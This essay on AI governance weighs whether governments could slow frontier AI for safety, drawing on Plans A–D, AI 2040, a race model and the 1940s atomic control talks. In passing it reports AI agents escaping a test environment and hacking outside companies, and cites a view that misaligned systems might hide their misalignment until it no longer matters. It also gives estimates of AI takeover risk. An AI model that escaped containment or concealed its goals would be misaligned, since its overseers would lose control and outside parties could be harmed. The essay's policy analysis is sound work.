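# Whether a government could be persuaded to slow AI development for safety, and how a leading AI company could work with it

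## The question and the background it needs

AI governance is the study and practice of steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, institutions and agreements. One practical question is whether anyone could persuade a national government to slow that development for safety, and what a company that builds the most advanced systems could do to help. For years, people discussed this mostly on specialist blogs and forums. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

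The question has three parts. Would a government act forcefully against developers it considers careless or hostile, at home or abroad? Would it slow its own developers while it believed they were ahead? And if it were willing, how could a leading company work with it?

Restricting a rival's AI development is a different decision from restricting one's own. A government that denies a rival chips gives up little itself, so a long record of doing this is weak evidence that it would hold back its own companies. That would mean giving up an advantage, perhaps for nothing if the rival carries on. A leading AI company working with the government faces a separate problem. The people who understand the technology best also earn their living from it, so officials have reason to discount what they say.

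### Models, leads and slowdowns

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The leading companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, are the ones that develop these models. They train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers depend on a narrow supply chain for these chips. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers that dependence a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

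A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. A pause is a complete stop to some kind of research, training or release, either for a set time or until some condition holds. In 2026 supporters of a slowdown also call it pacing, a vague term that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to define more precisely that August. Under IFP's definition, somebody first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. A company that crosses a threshold then has incentives to move chips and staff out of that research and into safety work, protection of society at large, or wider use of existing AI. Because a slowdown is relative to what would have happened otherwise, AI could still improve much faster under such a scheme than it does today. This baseline makes a slowdown easier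 to ask for than it sounds, but also harder to measure.

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Spending a lead means using that time for safety work instead of further capability, which shrinks the lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and contrasts it with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down knowing that others will pass it. Both are forms of unilateral restraint, in which a developer limits its own activity without a matching promise from anyone else.

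Joint restraint also requires verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping to the limit. One method is to place embedded evaluators inside the companies. These are outside assessors with nearly as much access as employees. If the parties are competing companies in the same country, an agreement to slow down can also violate antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

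### The case for more time and the case against delay

The basic argument for more time is that safety work is slow. If competition leaves too little time between one generation of AI systems and the next, developers will build the next generation before they know how to control it. Researchers fear what they call loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them. Small versions of this have already happened. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

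Misuse is a separate worry. IFP cites research in which existing AI models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. In some fields, a defence may take longer to develop than an attack, and faster AI progress leaves less time to develop it.

AI can also speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, more capable systems. IFP cites statements from the leadership of OpenAI and Anthropic anticipating full automation of their research by 2028. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. IFP also reports a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI will take over more than 99% of AI research and development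 tasks by 2032.

IFP concluded that rapid progress towards automation has empirical support, but that there is much weaker evidence on how large or dangerous any resulting acceleration would be. That seems right. The worry is that the jumps in capability that now come every few months might come every week, with fewer humans watching. A company that kept such systems for its own use could also gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

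But a slowdown might postpone the benefits of more capable AI, which could include faster economic growth and cures for diseases. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also challenges the sense of emergency. It argues that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects arrive only after people turn new methods into applications and spread them through the economy, with a speed limit at each stage. If so, society will have time to adapt without anyone slowing frontier AI development. The argument is stronger for jobs and productivity than for automated AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before the rest of the economy adopts it.

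Some of the more uncomfortable objections to slowing AI development come from people who favour restraint. Carlsmith thinks there is a strong case for being able to slow down, but lists ways it could do harm. Enforcing a limit across borders tends to concentrate power over AI among a few actors. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. A clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up while a limit is in place and then arrive all at once, before society has adapted to it.

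The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. *How to think about slowing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it would be a mistake for one careful leading company to slow down now, because it would become irrelevant and less careful companies would build the systems that matter. The post argues that even a joint slowdown by all the leading companies would be bad if it started too early, because they would use up their lead before "crunch time", the last stretch before dangerous systems arrive. It calls the same joint slowdown during crunch time "great". Anyone who accepts this argument has to persuade a government to be ready to act but to wait until crunch time.

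### Where the question came from

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which the researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2022, describes how people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Many had instead put their hopes in designing a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). Refusing to speed AI up was a more popular position than actively slowing it.

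In February of the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022), a list of problems he thought almost nobody was working on. One was what an AI lab or a government should do when it is close to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser called this the AI deployment problem, the question of how and when to build and use powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to building it.

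Karnofsky's appendix describes a company that is at least 95% confident that three more months of scaling up would produce a "virtual scientist" able to automate research. The company would need at least another year to be confident of controlling the system, and it has little idea how close its competitors are. It has to decide whether to build anyway, approach the other companies, or go to its government. If it approaches the other companies, it must decide what to show them, and if it goes to its government, it must decide exactly what to ask for and from whom. Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what such a company should do.

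In the same appendix, he also asked what can be learned from history and current policy about how likely different governments are to understand and reduce catastrophic risks, and what the prospects are for deliberate, enforceable coordination between governments and between labs. These questions lead naturally to whether a government that is ahead would agree to slow its own side, though he did not put it in those words.

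*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) gave a fuller picture that December. It compared AI development to a race in which anyone who runs too fast can set off a mine that kills all the runners. Karnofsky hoped that careful developers and governments would together have the power to contain careless ones. In the process he imagined, researchers first develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to build or release systems that fail them. Newcomers feel pressure from employees and investors to promise the same, and governments later write similar rules into regulations and treaties. In the most extreme stage, governments watch for dangerous projects in other countries and stop them, by means that range from sanctions to cyberattacks and even military force. Karnofsky expected that in a dire case they might have to act on limited information.

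Most of this concerns the first of the three parts, force against careless developers. He was less hopeful about the second, and wrote that the world was very far from one in which the key people in companies and governments understood the risks and were ready to act on them. He also did not want careful developers to stop altogether, because careless ones would then own the most powerful systems.

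A passage in the minefield essay describes two hypothetical companies that would each love to go slowly and race only because they fear each other. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Carlsmith doubts that this model fits and gives a toy example. In it, a government expects a 50% chance of human extinction if its own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is going to rush, rushing looks better. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the extinction risk from 10% to 50%, and victory may well not be worth that. If it isn't, each side does best by matching the other (a "stag hunt"), and mutual restraint can last once both expect it.

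This conclusion depends on how bad a government thinks its rival's victory would be. If extinction is worth 0 and a world led by its own side is worth 1, rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world that follows. If that value is halfway between the values of the government's own victory and its rival's, restraint is better as long as the rival's victory is worth more than about 0.11. A government that considers defeat no better than extinction would still race under these assumptions.

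This game does not describe a government that puts the risk of extinction near zero. Karnofsky made a related point in July 2025, after joining Anthropic, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejected the idea that everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race, and said that too many of those involved actually want to race. If he is right, a well-designed treaty won't help until someone changes their minds.

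### What a government can do

"Slowing AI" covers at least five different acts.

- A government can block a release, by forbidding a company to offer a finished model to the public or ordering it to withdraw one.
- It can limit training, by capping the computing power or restricting the kinds of research that go into more capable models.
- It can cut off inputs such as chips, at home through regulation or abroad through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.
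- It can take over development, by putting private projects under state control or replacing them with one of its own.
- It can sign an agreement in which several governments accept the same limit.

Blocking a model's release protects the public from it but leaves the company free to use it in-house, including for AI research, so it does little to slow recursive self-improvement. A government that cuts off chips hurts a rival most and may not slow its own side at all.

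A government takeover of AI development could slow it, but without restraints the state project might simply be a faster competitor. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US government eventually bar private companies from working on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" instead (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes restraints for such a project, including a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model.

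Legal power is also a constraint. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that a comprehensive American oversight regime, such as licensing for frontier developers, would probably need substantial new legislation, and that until it passes the government has to work with its existing powers. Winter and Bullock want governments to introduce reporting requirements, protect whistleblowers and build the capacity to test models now, and to decide on tougher rules later. They argue that rules that come too early may stifle useful work or lock in bad designs, but that by the time the danger is plain it may be too late to build an agency that can handle it.

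Companies would have to supply much of the information. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk arising from AI-accelerated research. This at least partly answers Karnofsky's question about what a company should bring to its government.

### Six questions for each case

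Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, biology and industrial chemicals. These cases differ so much that people can easily pick whichever one suits their argument. Asking the same six questions about each case makes it harder to be selective.

1. Who asked for restraint? A warning from scientists, a proposal from a rival and a request from the company that stands to lose money reach officials with very different credibility.
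2. Did the government think it was ahead? The belief matters more than the fact. In the late 1950s the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and acted on the estimate.
3. What did it think the technology was worth? Giving up a weapon that generals consider useless is a much smaller thing than giving up one they expect to win wars with, or an industry that drives economic growth.
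4. Could compliance be checked? A government may want a limit and still refuse it because the other side could cheat unseen. It may also accept one that nobody can check, if cheating would gain the other side little.
5. Who bore the cost? Restraint comes more cheaply when the losses fall on foreigners, or on a company that already has a substitute to sell.
6. What happened afterwards? Some limits last for decades, and others collapse or drive the work into secret programmes. A signing ceremony looks the same in either case.

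## What a lead buys, and when a leader would give some of it up

A leader that slows down can gain no more time than the length of its lead. Suppose a follower needs nine months to reach the leader's present capability, and both normally move at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in nine months. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower takes eighteen months to catch up, but the leader makes nine months' worth of progress in that time, so it is again only nine months behind where it would have been at full speed. A longer delay would require a bigger lead or a follower that also slows down.

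### Plans A to D

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranked the options by how much political will each needs. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Misalignment risk is the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and, in the worst case, take control from humans.

- **Plan A** needs a strong international agreement, which gives the world about ten years of slower, controlled progress and heavy investment in safety.
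- **Plan B** needs the support of the US government but no agreement. The government secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety.
- **Plan C** needs only a leading company that cares. It spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety work, then hands further research over to AI systems that it hopes it can trust.
- **Plan D** has almost no support. A small team inside the company gets a little computing power and does what it can.

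Greenblatt guesses that the chance of an AI takeover is about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to prevent one. Although he considers Plan A much safer, he concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its forecast scenario *AI 2027*, uses the same letters slightly differently. Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, describes a Plan B in which the US government builds a lead of at least a year, works with willing AI projects and sabotages the others, including Chinese ones. Marsh thinks Plan A would carry at most half the existential risk of Plan B, but considers Plan A the least likely of the four.

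In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full proposal written as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors, who include Greenblatt, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. One of them, Eli Lifland, compared the alternatives, assuming that each starts in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates, which are shown in the table. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

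| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slowdown agreed with China, with verification | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme, with the time gained spent on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
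| C: leading company spends part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its chance of avoiding a takeover is fifteen percentage points higher. The extra time alone can hardly explain that, so most of the gain must come from how the leading company uses its staff and computing power. The same holds on a larger scale for Plan A, which takes six times as long as Plan D but gives safety work a million researcher-years instead of 200.

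*AI 2040* has several authors, who disagree sharply about how much a few months would help. According to Hamamoto, two of them, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. If Greenblatt is right, one careful company with a decent lead could do a lot of good without government involvement. Kokotajlo explained his pessimism in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. A capable but misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing and fixing each failure. He also expects them to have to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, though trustworthy AI researchers might finish in a few.

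Plan C has a more immediate problem. When the AI Futures Project compared its earlier forecasts with what happened in 2025, it found the gap between the leading companies was closer to 0–2 months than the 3–9 months it had expected. A company with a one-month lead can't slow down for nine months and stay ahead. It can ask its competitors to slow down too, which may violate antitrust law, or it can ask the government to slow down all the companies.

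### What Plan A asks of the leader

The scenario *AI 2040* describes a government that decides to give up its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains why. After several alarming advances, the US government sees that it has lost control of events but fears that China would pull ahead if it regulated alone. The president therefore proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would welcome an enforced tie. Each country then inspects the other's data centres. They halt all new training at first, restart it in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capabilities, and pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts.

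China's motives in *AI 2040* are fairly easy to believe, but America's are harder to believe. Alexander openly acknowledges that *AI 2040* stipulates wise choices by America while requiring everyone else to behave realistically. So it is useful for working out what a government could do once it had decided to slow down, but it gives almost no evidence that a government would decide to.

The proposal also requires much more of the leader than a pause. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, partly so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices, and he wants other companies and countries to catch up. To make the arrangement reversible, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since the deal if it collapsed, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. But nobody can unpublish research, so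 if the deal failed after five years, the United States would return to its old quantity of chips without regaining its lead. A president would have to value the years of safety work more than that advantage, and say so in public.

Even then the time would be limited. Alexander thinks an agreement that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. By the group's calculations, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also gain a decisive advantage after a decade or more. And as chips and algorithms improve, somebody could eventually train a dangerous model on equipment too small to find. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a "Plan S", which would shut down frontier development indefinitely, but rejects it mainly on the expectation that such a deal would collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done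 in the meantime.

### A model of the race

A long enough lead can also protect safety without any agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how long the lead must be. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

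Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so Δ = 0.2 means the leader is ahead by a fifth of that gain. The follower has two choices.

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own precautions until it wins. To overcome a disadvantage of Δ, it needs a safety level just below s − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is just under s − Δ.

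The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower will undercut it. The leader therefore settles at s = Δ/e, or at complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5. Under maximum enmity, the leader would need a lead of 0.5, two and a half times as large, to reach that safety level.

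Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this derivation e is the follower's enmity, or how much it would hate to lose. A leader that wants room to be careful can therefore try to reduce its rival's fear of defeat, for example by promising to share the benefits of success. If the rival believes the promise, this is an easier way to gain safety than lengthening the lead, and it may be the model's most practical lesson.

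In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about the competition raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and random capabilities between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster averages two-thirds if both teams know both capabilities, and one-half if neither knows even its own. The risk is higher with full information because a team that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. With five fully informed teams, the average rises to five-sixths. These results conflict with Plan A's demand for total research transparency unless transparency comes with an enforceable limit, which would stop teams from acting on the knowledge that a rival is close. Without a limit, transparency might be worse than secrecy, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

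The model assumes that everyone agrees about the danger. Karnofsky objected to treating the race as a coordination problem on the grounds that too many of the people involved want to race, and a small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower believes that precautions are pointless because powerful AI will be safe anyway. It now expects 1 from winning and 1 − e from losing, so it will drop all its precautions whenever that would put it in front. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping s at or below Δ. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.4, safety falls from 0.5 back to 0.2. Goodwill between the teams no longer helps, and safety would rise only if the lead grew or the follower changed its mind about the risk.

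Many people do hold something like that follower's view. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, on the blog thezvi, collects responses to the proposal, and the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that he hardly knew where to start, because the gap is so wide between people who expect superintelligence to be nearly all-powerful and people who don't. The post rejects the sceptics' view but accepts that anyone who holds it should oppose Plan A.

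The model omits governments, treaties, theft of research and attacks on rivals. Its teams move only once, so they cannot build, use up or lose a lead. Most importantly, a leader that is sure of winning has nothing else to gain, so it always uses its advantage to be more cautious. Real governments and companies can usually use an advantage for other things.

### Whether a longer lead makes restraint more likely

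American companies and officials often defend a longer lead on grounds of safety as well as power. Marsh gives the safety argument, which is that a country further ahead can put a larger share of its resources into safety without losing first place. Anthropic makes its own case for keeping America ahead in a post that sets out two scenarios for 2028. It calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and says that American export controls on chips have worked very well. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

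But a longer lead also makes racing more attractive to the leader. Marsh explains this through each side's best alternative to a deal. To use invented numbers, if the US government rates a race at 5 out of 10 and a deal with China at 6, it will sign. If a longer lead then makes the race look safer and raises its rating to 7, the US will no longer want the deal unless China can offer enough to make up the difference. China will want the deal more than before, because its own prospects in a race have worsened. A longer American lead may therefore get a reluctant China to negotiate, but if the US is the reluctant party, it probably keeps the US from negotiating.

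Companies can make the same choice. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, the leading American company pauses grudgingly and its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can put a fifth of their computing power into safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China. Automated AI research resumes. This seems so plausible because everyone in the story could describe it as responsible behaviour. The lead over China gives the companies room for some caution, but they also use the need to keep it as a reason not to accept more.

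Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that racing for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government races because it believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. If so, the losing side has a strong motive to attack before the race ends. The leader also has to hurry, which raises the chance that it loses control of what it builds. Even if it wins safely, a few people at home would hold enough power to threaten its democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a problem of trust, like Carlsmith's "stag hunt".

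A government could accept only part of this argument and still be worried by it. Even a government that is confident in its engineers should expect a desperate rival to be dangerous. But the argument is less persuasive to a government that thinks AI will be very useful though far from decisive. Such a government would see AI as a reason to compete and would not expect anyone to start a war over it.

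Kokotajlo makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't use them to win a struggle for power at home. He thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on its developers, and that superintelligence would be extremely useful in domestic politics. Americans would then have reasons to hold back that don't depend on China. But the reason based on domestic politics should appeal more to Congress and the courts than to a president, who might be the one to gain the power.

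How much a leader gives up by slowing also depends on how its rivals make progress. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Anthropic's post similarly attributes China's position near the frontier partly to "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, but it treats these attacks as something to stop.

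Both conclusions can be right, but Kokotajlo's needs a qualification. If the leader stops advancing, a follower that learns by copying can still catch up, because there is plenty left to copy. The follower slows down when it has caught up and has to do its own research. Heavy copying therefore protects the leader somewhat from falling behind, but much less from losing its lead. A president who wanted to stay level with China could slow down with less risk to that goal than one who wanted to stay ahead.

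### What people do in simulations

No government has yet faced this choice over superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds, choosing research and policies while facilitators decide the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 runs of the game over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements that they had trouble making robust. The facilitators became convinced that races are destabilising and that cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

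This is weak evidence about how often real officials would make such agreements. The people who design a game decide how dangerous its AI is, and the players know they are there to explore AI risk. A player who gives up a lead doesn't have to defend the decision to voters, generals or investors. The conclusions also rest on the facilitators' experience of running games, with no comparison group of officials making real decisions. The players' difficulty in keeping agreements together deserves more weight than their willingness to sign them, because it appeared even though they had so little to lose.

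RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run "Day After" exercises in which players act as senior US national security officials during an AI crisis. These exercises are closer to the real setting but mostly test how a government reacts once something has gone wrong. A leader that gives up some of its lead for safety has to act earlier, while its systems still appear to be working.

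## The American atomic monopoly, 1944 to 1950

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country that had tested an atomic bomb. Scientists asked its leaders to share control of the technology before the bomb existed, and again during the monopoly. Later they asked the government not to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but it kept developing nuclear weapons throughout the period. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about technologies such as AI. They warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the reasoning of the people involved is better evidence than the outcome itself.

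### The letter of 1939

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was working on them. Critics conclude from the letter that telling a government how powerful a technology is may only make it build that technology sooner. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) compares AI scientists with Szilard and Einstein, and says their letter set off the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

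The letter probably did much less than that. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, said in a 1965 lecture excerpted by Longreads (2015) that Einstein's letter had "very little effect". Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, and the physicists got $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) describes the committee as badly run and says it held the programme back for years. British scientists meanwhile worked out much of the theory and sent a report, which the committee's head filed away without showing it to his own scientists. The programme took off only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew to the United States and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the programme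 in the last three years of the war as in the first three.

This weakens the example more than it weakens the objection. Oliphant and Lawrence were also scientists telling a government what a technology could do, and they succeeded because they had evidence that it would work. Open publication had a similar effect in Germany. Szilard had begged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but Joliot-Curie's team published its key measurement on 22 April 1939. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed. A vague warning may do little harm or good, while detailed proof of what a technology can do starts programmes. Anyone who wants a government to slow down has to supply enough detail to be believed, and so still risks starting one.

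### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in 1943 and, in England, learned of the Allied bomb project. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, while neither side had much to give up. He thought the talks themselves would test Soviet sincerity, because each country would have to say what it was prepared to concede. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he argued that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

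Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Oppenheimer described both meetings in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed. Churchill spent much of his meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Roosevelt was friendly, and Bohr left much encouraged. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home and initialled a short note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944). It rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" of the project, though Bohr had proposed only a private conversation with one man. It also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

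Better-placed people got no further, so his failure can't be blamed only on his poor delivery. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, learned of the president's talks with Churchill only afterwards. In a letter that Atomic Archive reproduces as *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through". That month Bush and his colleague James Conant advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing the science under international inspection. Roosevelt died the following April without acting on any of this.

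Bohr had added in March 1945 that if the United States waited until its preparations were far advanced, its offer might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

### The Franck Report and the estimate that mattered

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They argued that a country that built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone to trust its proposals for a ban. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. But a panel of four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. With the experts divided, officials could follow the advice that suited their existing plans, and the United States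 bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

The Franck group thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty, and President Harry Truman believed that estimate in early 1946. Groves based it partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which nobody could challenge because he would not disclose it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how secrecy rules also silenced insiders such as Bush who expected a faster Soviet bomb. A rough check on Groves's estimate was possible without secret information. By one calculation they cite, annual Soviet economic output was about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

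Groves also made an early version of the argument that a lead makes everyone safer. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), he wrote that if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace "greatly increased". An official who believed both this and the twenty-year estimate had little reason to bargain.

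### How international ownership would have worked

Even so, official policy moved a long way towards sharing control. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with, and began to favour cooperation when it didn't. In January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee brought in a panel of consultants that included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

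The panel saw a problem with inspection, because a reactor programme for electricity shares mines, plants and materials with one for bombs. If countries ran these themselves, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant was serving an illegal purpose, and they might do so too late. The panel therefore proposed that no country should run them.

- A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium mine and every plant that could produce bomb material, and would do its own weapons research so that no government knew more than it did.
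- Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under licence, with fuel treated to make it useless for weapons.
- The authority would spread its plants across countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no one country would gain a decisive advantage.

Under this scheme, a national uranium mine would be a violation, so an inspector would no longer need to judge anyone's intentions. The panel relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

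The plan had one serious technical flaw. The panel hoped to "denature" fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would keep the fuel from exploding and be very hard to remove. Other scientists objected almost at once, and the method never worked well enough to rely on. Without it, much of the activity the plan left to individual countries would also have been dangerous.

### What Baruch changed

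Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

Baruch's best-known change was to sanctions: he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing decisions on atomic matters, so that a violator would face certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack. Acheson and others thought this would make no practical difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could go to war despite its veto. But the Soviet Union could see from the demand that a body with an American-led majority could authorise an attack on it. Baruch had also persuaded the American public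 that the change was essential, which left him little room to drop it.

The order of concessions was a more serious obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium and other atomic resources, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would hand over its own plants later and its bombs last, and could keep making bombs for most of that time. If the deal broke down after the survey, the Americans would still have their weapons and would have gained something close to a target list. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

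Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that every country renounce atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and punish violations under its own laws. Each government wanted the other to make the irreversible concession first. If Gromyko's deal broke down, the United States would have lost its bombs while the Soviet Union kept a huge army and a secret weapons programme.

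In December 1946, ten countries on the commission voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The commission dissolved in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes that the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

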